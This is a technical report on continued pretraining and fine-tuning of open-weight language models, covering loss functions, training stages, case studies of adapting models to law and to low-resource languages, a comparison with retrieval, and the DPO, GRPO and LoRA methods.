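# Continued Pretraining and Fine-Tuning of Open-Weight Models: When a Model Is Better as a Starting Point Than as a Finished Product

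## Base models, finished models and the training between them

Continued pretraining and fine-tuning train an existing language model further so that it does a particular job better. Both require access to the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training adjusts the weights, and whatever the model has learned is stored in them. Kimi K2.5, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1.04 trillion of them.

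A checkpoint is a copy of all of a model's weights at one moment of training. Developers save many during a run, partly to recover from crashes, and usually publish only one or two. Anyone who loads a checkpoint can run the model as it was at that point or continue training it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, run only on servers that the developer or its partners control, so outsiders cannot continue their training. An OECD article, *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, lists code, documentation and training data as other parts of a model, and a developer can publish some of these and keep the rest private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) calls a model "fully open" only if its data, code and weights are all public. Its own Olmo 3 family qualifies, as do Stanford's Marin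 and the Swiss model Apertus. In its announcement of *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 argues that many useful changes require adding specialist knowledge well before the last stage of training, which outsiders can do only if they have the earlier checkpoints. Ai2 has an interest in that argument, but the practical point is sound, because someone who adapts a model without its data has to guess what text it has already seen.

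### The next-token loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that does come next in a real text, and changes the weights so that the real token gets a higher probability. The next-token loss measures how far the model still has to go. For a text of T tokens it is

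L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it on the basis of everything before it, and the sum runs over all T positions. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. A probability near 0 adds a great deal.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(L), and is easier to picture. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as an even guess among four tokens. Lower loss and lower perplexity are better. Perplexities are not directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, because each model averages over a different number of tokens.

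### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it reports the model's scores after each stage.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. It minimises the next-token loss over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers, and gives the model its command of language and most of its factual knowledge. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses much less text, chosen more carefully, and strengthens the model in fields that ordinary web text covers thinly, above all mathematics and code. Many developers then add a context extension stage, in which they train the model on long documents so that it can handle long inputs. The table shows scores for the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, across these stages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional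 knowledge, and the maths and code columns are averages over several tests.

| Stage just completed | Tokens in that stage | Maths | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 23.5 | 19.8 | 62.3 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | 59.8 | 31.9 | 66.9 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.9 |

The maths score more than doubled after training on less than 2% more text. Some of that gain may come from practice with the format of the tests, since Ai2 chose the midtraining data to raise these abilities and included worked reasoning and instruction examples. Long-context training then lowered the maths score by about five points (last row).

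Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) ran a cleaner test of whether midtraining helps later training, reported in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They pretrained small models on web text, replaced part of that text with specialised data from a set point in the run onwards, and then fine-tuned every version on the same target datasets. For their largest model, with a billion parameters, switching to a mix containing 20% code after about a tenth of the run lowered the loss on unseen Python code after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888 (a fall in perplexity from about 8.8 to 6.6). A mix with extra maths did not change the Python loss. The fine-tuning procedure was the same in each case, so the gain came from the checkpoint it began with. However, these models are tiny by current standards, the code was introduced far earlier than midtraining began for Olmo 3, and a lower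 loss on code does not show that a model can write working programs.

Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts paired with good responses. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems and rewards the attempts that a program verifies as correct. Together, these methods train the model to answer requests, refuse harmful ones and, if it is a reasoning model, write out long reasoning before answering. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 66.2 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7 after preference fine-tuning and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. A longer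 run of reinforcement learning later raised the score to 78.1.

The share of effort that goes into post-training varies widely. For the first release of that model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days for everything up to the end of long-context training and about nine for post-training. The largest companies have shifted toward post-training. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing, in which pretraining falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. These estimates cover only two closed companies, so they can't establish whether the makers of open-weight models are following the same path. If they are, someone who starts from a checkpoint without post-training now forgoes much more of the developer's work than they would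 have two years ago.

### The same prompt, before and after post-training

*Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book, a course on post-training, illustrates the difference by giving the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had no post-training. The model continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moves on to John McCain and the Senate.

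The correct answer comes first. The rest is a reasonable guess at how some document might have continued, which is all the next-token loss rewards. Nothing in the objective marks the point where the reader has the answer. A finished model would name Bush in a sentence, perhaps add his years in office, and stop. If the prompt is a question, a base model may answer it, or it may instead produce a list of further quiz questions, because web pages that contain one such question tend to contain many.

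Nobody would want to sell this model as an assistant, but its behavior is a much smaller problem for someone who plans to train it further. The fact about Bush is already in the weights, and supervised fine-tuning can teach the model to answer and stop. The model has no fixed manner yet, which may even be an advantage if the person adapting it wants a different one from the developer's.

### Two meanings of "base"

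In the strict sense, a base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Models released as "base" do not always fit this definition. The American company Arcee AI published three checkpoints from a single training run of its 400-billion-parameter model. TrueBase was taken 10 trillion tokens into the run and has seen no instruction data. Base comes from the end of pretraining, at 17 trillion tokens, and Arcee AI's model card for *Trinity-Large-Base* places it after midtraining and context extension but before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Preview has had light post-training and can chat. Arcee AI made TrueBase for researchers because, according to the company's *Trinity Large*, most "base" releases already have some instruction data in them. Olmo 3's midtraining data, for example, includes instruction data.

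"Base model" can also mean whatever checkpoint somebody builds on. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trained its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor's research team, 2026) repeatedly calls Kimi K2.5 the "base model", and Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* calls it "an open base model". Kimi K2.5 is not a base model in the strict sense, however. According to NVIDIA's page for *Kimi-K2.5*, Moonshot built it by training Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, and it can hold conversations and answer either instantly or after reasoning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains one checkpoint and no separate base version. So Cursor appears to have started from a finished model, trained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning.

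The two meanings cause confusion because advice about "training from a base model" may refer to either kind of checkpoint. From here on, "base model" has only the strict sense. It still applies after midtraining, even if that included a little instruction data. A "finished model" has been through post-training and is released for direct use, whether its maker calls it an instruct, chat or reasoning model. The "starting checkpoint" is the one someone begins training from, whatever its history, and "adaptation" is any further training of a released model to make it do something different or better.

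Liu and colleagues use "continued pretraining" for a complete switch to specialised text and "midtraining" for training that keeps general text in the mix. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, finds that usage varies from paper to paper and that the two are nearly the same in practice. He distinguishes them by purpose, with midtraining usually a planned stage in making the original model, and continued pretraining usually a matter of taking an existing model, often from another organisation, and specialising it. This report uses his distinction below because it is more useful for people adapting models, who often keep general text in the mix to prevent the loss of earlier abilities.

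### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Anyone adapting a model can only start from available weights, so the best open-weight models limit how good the starting point can be. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days they trail the best closed models. He used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

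On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Each gap grows daily until someone releases better open weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out on November 4. The gaps are similar to earlier ones, as Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in early 2025. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

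A developer adapting an open-weight model today therefore starts about three months behind the best closed product, or six months if the model must be American. But general ability should not be the main concern when the model is meant for one kind of work. The index also scores models as released, whereas the developer needs to know how a model will perform after more training.

Cursor considered two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, and built on Kimi K2.5 even though it scored lower on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the working sessions of the company's own engineers. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 to GLM-5's 42.7, then reached 61.3 after Cursor trained it further. Cursor's research team had left agent benchmarks out of the comparison, reasoning that reinforcement learning changes those abilities too much for early scores to be a good guide. The team instead compared the models on coding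 knowledge, keeping track of changes to a file, predicting Cursor's private code, and running efficiently on its systems. Cursor reports no equivalent training run for GLM-5, so GLM-5 may still have been the better starting point.

Let S(m, C) be model m's score on a developer's target task after further training with budget C, which covers data, method and computing power. The best finished product is the model with the highest S(m, 0), its score without further training. The best starting point is the model with the highest S(m, C) for the developer's budget. When are these different models, and can anyone tell before doing the training?

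## How continued pretraining works

Someone adapting a model who has a large collection of specialist text can use part of the budget C for continued pretraining. Training still minimizes the next-token loss, but on different text. The step size also changes, because the weights already hold abilities worth keeping.

Continued pretraining is older than chat assistants. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan et al., 2020) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on text from four fields and improved its accuracy on most of the classification tasks tested. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim et al., 2024) used larger models, with up to 10 billion parameters. It raised the learning rate again, then lowered it, and mixed in some of the old text. The result roughly matched a model trained from scratch on the old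 and new text together. Current runs still use all three measures.

In 2026, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and owns the Reuters news agency, adapted two open-weight models from Alibaba for legal, tax and news work. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe the process in detail in *Thomson*. The larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters to process each token. The company started from finished models, which is unusual, and later averaged the new weights with the old ones to recover lost abilities. DatologyAI, a firm that prepares training data, helped to build the dataset and co-wrote that part of the account, so it has an interest in concluding that careful data preparation is worthwhile.

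### Selecting the text

Thomson Reuters began with more than 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text. It trained on 200 billion, about 1% as many.

The company first converted everything to a common format. Court opinions and regulatory filings come with page artefacts and broken characters, and training teaches the model to predict those just as it teaches it to predict a rule of law. The company then removed exact duplicates from the sources that had many, because a document that appears fifty times has fifty times the weight in the loss, which encourages the model to memorise it.

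The company then removed test questions from the data, a step called decontamination, because a model that has read the questions in training will get a score that means little. The filter looked for 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens) that a document shared with any of the tests. The company did this before selecting any documents because the later steps favour documents that resemble the model's intended tasks, and test questions closely resemble those tasks. A paraphrased question can still get through if it shares no 13-gram with the original.

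Quality filters then discarded very short, repetitive or badly formatted documents and selected fluent, informative ones. Finally, the company raised the share of documents similar to the work it wanted the model to do.

All of these filters need thresholds, and testing thresholds on a 397-billion-parameter model would be very expensive. Chen and colleagues instead tested them on two 8-billion-parameter models, using public text in place of the private documents. Small trials produce small differences in scores, which noise can hide. To find tests that register progress, the team scored twelve checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B, saved between 1 billion and 3.9 trillion tokens into its pretraining, and kept the tests on which later checkpoints reliably did better. Fewer than a third of the tests showed a rank correlation above 0.7 between tokens seen and score, which suggests that running a few standard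 benchmarks is an unreliable way to choose data.

### Rewriting documents

The final mix had about 67 billion tokens each of proprietary documents, synthetic rewrites of those documents, and general text.

The second part was meant to make the reasoning in a text easier to find, as one of the rewrites shows. The original is a court opinion about prisoners who challenged their transfer to other prisons, and the rule that decides the case is buried in dense prose between strings of citations. A language model turned the opinion into a case study with the same facts. The case study describes the situation, lists the legal questions, answers them in order, and ends with a review question and its answer.

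Training on several versions of a document, including question-and-answer versions, helps because a model can learn to continue a document without being able to use the information in it. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on raw documents often led to shallow memorisation, with poor recall and reasoning. Several versions give the model more ways to recall the same fact, and the question-and-answer form resembles the examples used in post-training.

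Besides taking compute, rewriting documents with a model can introduce mistakes that the next model then learns. Asking for a new version of a real document, rather than an original text on the subject, reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Chen and colleagues list hallucinations in synthetic data as a problem for future work.

### Replay data

The last third was replay data, which is general text that helps a model keep its earlier abilities. Training on the mix minimises a weighted average of three losses:

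L = w_p L_proprietary + w_s L_synthetic + w_r L_replay

where each weight w is the share of that kind of text, here about 1/3. If w_r were zero, a change to the weights that improved legal prediction and ruined the model's Python would count as pure progress. With replay in the mix, the same change raises the third loss. The price is that a third of the computing goes to text of a kind the model already handles.

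There is no standard share of replay data. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese legal model, describes a 200-gigabyte corpus of 20% legal text and 80% general text, more than twice Thomson's share of replay. The developers chose this ratio to protect the model's general abilities.

The quality of the replay text matters too. In small-scale trials, Chen and colleagues replaced replay data drawn from Dolmino, the public midtraining set for Olmo 2, with DatologyAI's own mixture of web text, mathematics, code, other languages and a few instruction examples. The average score on three coding tests rose by 5.4 percentage points, and scores on two reading tests rose by 7.2 points (PubMedQA, biomedical questions) and 4.5 points (BoolQ, yes-or-no questions). The trials compared two replay sets, so they don't measure the benefit of replay over none. The results also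 favor DatologyAI's own data, which is a reason for caution. Still, coding gains of that size are striking in a project about law, and they suggest that developers adapting a model should choose replay data carefully.

### Setting the learning rate

At each step, the training program computes a direction in which to change the weights and then moves them some distance that way:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t u_t

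Here θ_t is the full set of weights at step t, u_t is the update that the optimiser computes from the current batch of text, and η_t is the learning rate. Training becomes unstable and the loss can jump if η_t is too large, while the model will have barely changed by the end of the training data if η_t is too small.

The best rate depends on both the model and the data, so developers look for it with short pilot runs. Thomson Reuters tried a range of rates on each model, for under 20 billion tokens and with everything else fixed, and chose the one with the lowest stable loss. That rate also produced the strongest checkpoint after weight averaging. This is useful because measuring the loss in a pilot run takes far less compute than measuring the quality of a final model.

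At the start of a run, the learning rate climbs from near zero to its chosen value over a warm-up period. A released checkpoint has usually finished its previous training at a very low rate, and the new text is unfamiliar, so the first updates can be large. The optimiser also scales its updates by running averages of recent gradients, which are unreliable after only a few batches. Full-sized steps at that point could damage the model before it has learned anything from the new text.

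After the warm-up, the rate falls. Large steps make quick progress early on, but later they keep overshooting, and smaller ones let the weights settle. Thomson Reuters used inverse-square-root decay:

η_t = η_peak × √(t_w / t)

where t_w is the step at which the warm-up ends. Suppose that is step 1,000. The rate would then be half its peak at step 4,000 and a quarter at step 16,000.

Many developers instead use cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate from its peak to its minimum along half a cosine wave, ending at a planned final step. If they decide halfway through to train for longer, the rate is already too low for the new plan. The inverse-square-root formula has no final step, so training can continue for as long as it seems useful, but the formula never brings the rate close to zero on its own. Thomson Reuters therefore added a linear decline to the minimum over the last 20% of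 the tokens.

### The size of the run

Each step processed 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 4,194,304 tokens in total. At that rate, 200 billion tokens took about 47,700 steps, and the final decline took up roughly the last 9,500.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. Two of them are the multiplication and addition that produce a prediction, and the other four go into working out how to change the weights. For the larger model, this gives

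6 × 17 billion × 200 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations.

The estimate leaves out some of the work, such as comparing tokens across a long sequence, but it is close enough to show the scale. By the same formula, the main pretraining stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. Thomson Reuters used about a twelfth as many for substantial continued pretraining of a model with more than fifty times as many parameters, because only 17 billion of those parameters were active and the training text was much shorter.

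Training on 8,192-token sequences made the model lose some of its ability to handle long inputs. The company tested an extra stage of training on long documents, which restored that ability, but dropped the stage because weight averaging and post-training recovered most of it without the extra training.

### Adapting a model to a new language

Thomson Reuters changed many things at once, so we can't tell from its results which changes are needed to adapt a model. Language studies are simpler because researchers can vary the text while keeping the rest of the training the same. A model that knows little of a language also has plenty to gain from training on more of it.

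In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) adapted Llama 2 7B, a base model trained on very little Portuguese. They trained one version on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese web text, and another on two passes through only the educational and scientific documents, which total about 10 billion tokens. They tested both on more than 40 Portuguese tasks, scored so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

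The original model scored 29.5. The version trained on all 100 billion tokens scored 34.6, and the version trained on the filtered text scored 37.6 with a fifth of the computing. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 34.5 and 36.3 for the two trained versions, which doesn't change the order.) A third version, trained on a random 20 billion tokens, scored 32.9, so filtering added 4.7 points for the same amount of training. The filtered version's largest gains over the 100-billion-token version were in general knowledge, at 8.9 points, and school and university exams, at 7.8. Its score on text understanding was the same.

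The advantage disappeared in a 1.1-billion-parameter model, which scored 13.7 when trained on the filtered text and 14.4 when trained on the full corpus. The researchers suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to benefit from better text. The tests may also have been too hard to show a difference, since both versions scored below random guessing on the exams.

In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, the same group (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2026) then tested whether rewriting could make good text more useful for training. They started with two sets of 10 billion Portuguese tokens, one with high scores for educational or scientific content and one with low scores. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote every document in four ways: in simpler language, in the style of an encyclopaedia, in technical language, and as questions and answers. With the good text, Llama 2 7B scored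 41.0 after training on the originals and rewrites together, compared with 37.7 after the same total amount of training on the originals alone, repeated. With the poor text, the score rose only from 35.2 to 35.8.

The researchers conclude that rewriting multiplies the quality of the source text but can't replace it. This is plausible, but each figure comes from a single run, and the models trained with rewrites also saw about four times as much distinct text. The researchers argue that extra variety alone would have helped both sets equally. I don't think that follows, or at least the experiment doesn't establish it, because fresh material helps more when it is good. On general knowledge, training on the good text gave a score of 48.2 without rewrites but only 44.8 with them, as one would expect if the rewriting model had garbled some facts.

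Ten billion tokens is a small corpus for Portuguese but would be an enormous one for Wolof, which 23 million people speak, mostly in Senegal. For *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof text. They tested whether it was worth training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model, on this text before supervised fine-tuning.

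Continued pretraining before fine-tuning did not help overall. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is usually the maximum, the unadapted model averaged 0.31 across all skills. Fine-tuning alone raised the average to 0.35, while continued pretraining followed by fine-tuning lowered it to 0.30. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the extra stage raised the Wolof generation score only from 0.26 to 0.27 and lowered the Wolof understanding score from 0.26 to 0.22. The code score fell from 0.80 in the original model to 0.30 after fine-tuning alone, and to 0.16 with both stages. The fine-tuning set held about 109 million tokens, most of them Wolof, so it already contained several times as much Wolof as the raw corpus.

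Results for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, are harder to interpret. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) continued pretraining three models on 10,000 Bashkir documents, then fine-tuned them to classify articles. Both stages used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The table shows each result without and with the continued pretraining. The classification scores are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and counts every category equally. Higher macro-F1 and lower perplexity are better.

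| Model | Perplexity | News or analysis | 19 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.48 → 21.63 | 0.681 → 0.721 | 0.298 → 0.282 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.81 → 35.23 | 0.674 → 0.701 | 0.153 → 0.166 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 12.70 → 12.37 | 0.748 → 0.748 | 0.332 → 0.366 |

After continued pretraining, Mistral-7B became worse at predicting Bashkir but better at telling news from analysis. Arabov and Khaybullina also fine-tuned the models with smaller LoRA matrices and no continued pretraining. With this setup, Phi-3-mini scored 0.702 on the first task and YandexGPT scored 0.368 on the second, both slightly higher than with continued pretraining. Mistral-7B scored 0.709 on the first task, about one point lower than with continued pretraining. Since each setting was run only once, most of the apparent benefit of continued pretraining could come from the choice of fine-tuning settings.

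The amount of good text looks like the main difference between the Portuguese successes and the other two cases. The filtered Portuguese corpus was more than 700 times the size of the Wolof one. But the Portuguese runs also began from a base model and updated all of its weights, whereas the Wolof run began from a finished model, which had more abilities that further training could erase. A useful experiment would train copies of one model on 10 million, 100 million, a billion and 10 billion tokens of the same language, then fine-tune each copy identically. Until someone does this, the amount of text needed for continued pretraining to help is a guess.

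### Medicine and law

Large general models have already been trained on a good deal of medical and legal text, so continued pretraining has less to add in these fields. Perplexity still tends to improve. *Mecellem Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on Turkish legal text, and perplexity fell by 32% in health law and 30% in intellectual property law, from a starting point below 5 in both.

Lower perplexity may only mean that the model has learned a field's writing style. In *MedLLM* (2026), a model with 0.1 billion parameters halved its perplexity on medical text within 10,000 steps. Its accuracy on MedMCQA, a medical exam with four options per question, reached only 27.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that small can store few facts, and a larger one would probably retain more. But the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity was not the most accurate, so selecting checkpoints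 by perplexity is risky.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law across 17 fields, allows a comparison at a more useful size. Four Thai models start from the same version of Qwen3-8B-Base, which their makers had further pretrained on Thai text. Alibaba's finished model, Qwen3-8B, comes from the same base without that extra pretraining. All five scored within 0.9 points of one another in every setting, and two of the Thai models scored about half a point higher than Qwen3-8B. The models' post-training also differed, so weaker post-training of the Thai models might have hidden a real gain in knowledge. Even so, someone who only wanted answers about Thai law would have got nearly the same results from Qwen3-8B, which is free to download.

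*DocTalk* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It compares models on clinical questions before any training for the task. BioMistral-7B, a medical model, did poorly on every measure, while general Llama and Mistral models did reasonably well. Two other medical models did about as well as the general ones or better. The models differ in too many ways to support strong conclusions about continued pretraining itself, but the comparison does show that a medical model can do worse than general ones on clinical questions.

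At Thomson Reuters, Chen and colleagues tried gentler versions of continued pretraining, with lower learning rates, fewer tokens or LoRA. Each reduced forgetting but also reduced the learning of legal and other specialist material by about as much. After post-training, none of the resulting models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining. The stage helped only when the company trained aggressively and then averaged the new weights with the earlier ones. These experiments started from a finished model, so the results may not apply to other starting points.

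### Retrieval as an alternative

Retrieval supplies documents to a model when someone uses it, without changing its weights. The developer splits a collection of documents into passages and builds a search index of them. When a user asks a question, a search system finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

Retrieval is well suited to facts that change. If a legislature amends a statute, the developer replaces one document. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge in the weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which continued pretraining struggled to teach models rare or recent facts.

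*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares continued pretraining with retrieval on questions about a small set of documents. Llama 3 8B Base answered 39.5% of the questions correctly with neither. Continued pretraining on synthetic text generated from the documents raised this to 56.2%, a gain of 16.7 percentage points. Giving the original model retrieval instead added 20.9 points. The trained model with retrieval did better than the original model with retrieval, so combining the two methods can help more than retrieval alone. Part of the gain from training came from the use of synthetic text, since plain copies of such a small collection would have given the model much less to learn from.

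Retrieval can fail because the search misses the right passage. If the model decides when to search, it may also not search when it needs to, and *From Memorization to Absorption* notes that this often happens when the model has just enough information to give a confident wrong answer. Retrieved passages also lengthen the prompt, which makes each query more expensive. And some skills can't be supplied by adding passages to the prompt. A few paragraphs of Wolof won't teach a model to write Wolof, and a page of case law won't teach it to interpret other cases well.

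In law, at least, giving a model a search tool seems to be a better first step than training it further. Apart from switching to a stronger model, only a tool for searching current law improved open-weight models' results on *NitiBench+*. Further training can also interfere with a model's use of search. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which was trained on Thai legal text, stopped calling the search tool and scored within 0.05 points of the model it came from.

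The interference can also be less visible. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that continued pretraining on legal text made Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B more accurate when they had either no documents or all the relevant ones, but less accurate when they had only some of them and should have declined to answer. The training had made them more likely to give an answer that the evidence didn't support. Real searches often return incomplete evidence, so anyone who plans to combine continued pretraining with retrieval should test the trained model with some of the relevant documents missing.

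## Fine-tuning methods and how much each one changes

Continued pretraining can teach a model a language or a body of case law, but the model must still learn to answer questions in a useful form. Fine-tuning teaches this with far less data, through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. With any of these methods, the developer can choose to update the whole model or only a small add-on.

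### Supervised fine-tuning

The data are prompts x paired with desired responses y, which may come from experts, a stronger model or the starting model itself. Training minimises

L_SFT = −log π_θ(y | x)

averaged over the dataset. Here θ is the model's weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole response y after the prompt x. This is the next-token loss again, applied only to the response.

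Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of the response, including tokens that don't affect its quality. If the expert who wrote the response restates the question before answering, the model learns to do the same, even if it would otherwise have answered directly. This makes supervised fine-tuning an efficient way to teach a house style, but the model picks up the writer's habits as well as their knowledge.

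### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the most common way to train on comparisons. Each example has a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for winner and loser). The loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Each ratio measures how much more likely a response has become since then. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much a given change in the ratios counts. With a high β the loss levels off after a small change, which keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

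With β = 0.1, the loss starts at −log σ(0) = 0.69, because both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the bracket becomes 10 and the loss falls to −log σ(1) = 0.31. But the loss would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 5 and that of the rejected one by 15, and the model would then be less likely to write the chosen response than before training.

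At Thomson Reuters, Chen and colleagues countered this by adding a supervised loss on the chosen response. They gave it a large weight for tasks with a strict format or a single correct answer, and little or none for tasks with many acceptable responses, such as those involving style. They also averaged the log-ratios over the tokens of each response so that length alone would not affect the comparison. Some of their pairs corrected the habit of answering research questions without using the available search tools. In the rejected response, the model answers immediately and cites pages it never retrieved, while in the chosen response it runs a search. A demonstration could also teach the model to search, but training on the pair directly makes the bad habit less likely as well.

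### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning the developer supplies prompts and a way to score responses, such as running code against tests, but no responses. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several responses to each prompt. The advantage A of a response is its reward minus the group's average reward, and training minimises, in simplified form,

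L_RL = −A log π_θ(y | x)

averaged over the responses. Apart from A, which can be negative, this is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own output.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. The right attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

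Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute, and each one provides little information. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, estimates about one bit per attempt, because the only outside feedback is whether the attempt succeeded. Supervised text provides roughly one bit per token.

### Training all the weights or a few

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It takes far more memory than running the model, since the computer also has to store a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for each weight. LoRA, which dates from 2021, freezes the original weights and adds a trainable correction to each chosen matrix W:

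W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the number in W. (In practice, a constant scales BA.) B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. But BA can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions.

LoRA saves less computing than memory. Full training performs roughly six operations on each weight for each token. Two of these calculate the change to the weight, and LoRA skips them for the frozen matrix, so a training step takes slightly more than two-thirds of the computing that full training does. The trained matrices, called an adapter, are easy to move, and one server can run many adapters on one copy of the original model.

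For some years it was unclear how much LoRA gave up in exchange. The title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, summarized one view. Thinking Machines then compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in every condition. On one instruction dataset and one reasoning dataset, high-rank LoRA learned about as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Low-rank adapters learned at a similar pace until they ran out of capacity, then slowed.

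The result depends on the set-up. LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and it had to cover the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. Adapting only the attention layers, as originally recommended, did worse even with the same number of trained parameters. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

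In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. This fits the estimate that each attempt provides one bit of information. At that rate, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide only 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters.

The model-hosting company Baseten (2025) found the same pattern when it trained a model to write clinical notes. With 30,000 examples, ranks 8 and above matched full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind.

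A rough calculation shows when LoRA should run out of capacity. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored up to two bits per parameter. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million parameters, enough to store 88 million bits, or very roughly 88 million tokens of text. That covers most fine-tuning sets but is more than 2,000 times too small for the 200 billion tokens of Thomson Reuters' continued pretraining. The estimate is only a guide because it assumes that the adapter memorises everything, which it need not do.

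*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways, so equal loss does not make them equivalent. Thinking Machines' supervised experiments measured loss on the new data, so they don't show whether LoRA preserves old abilities better than full fine-tuning.

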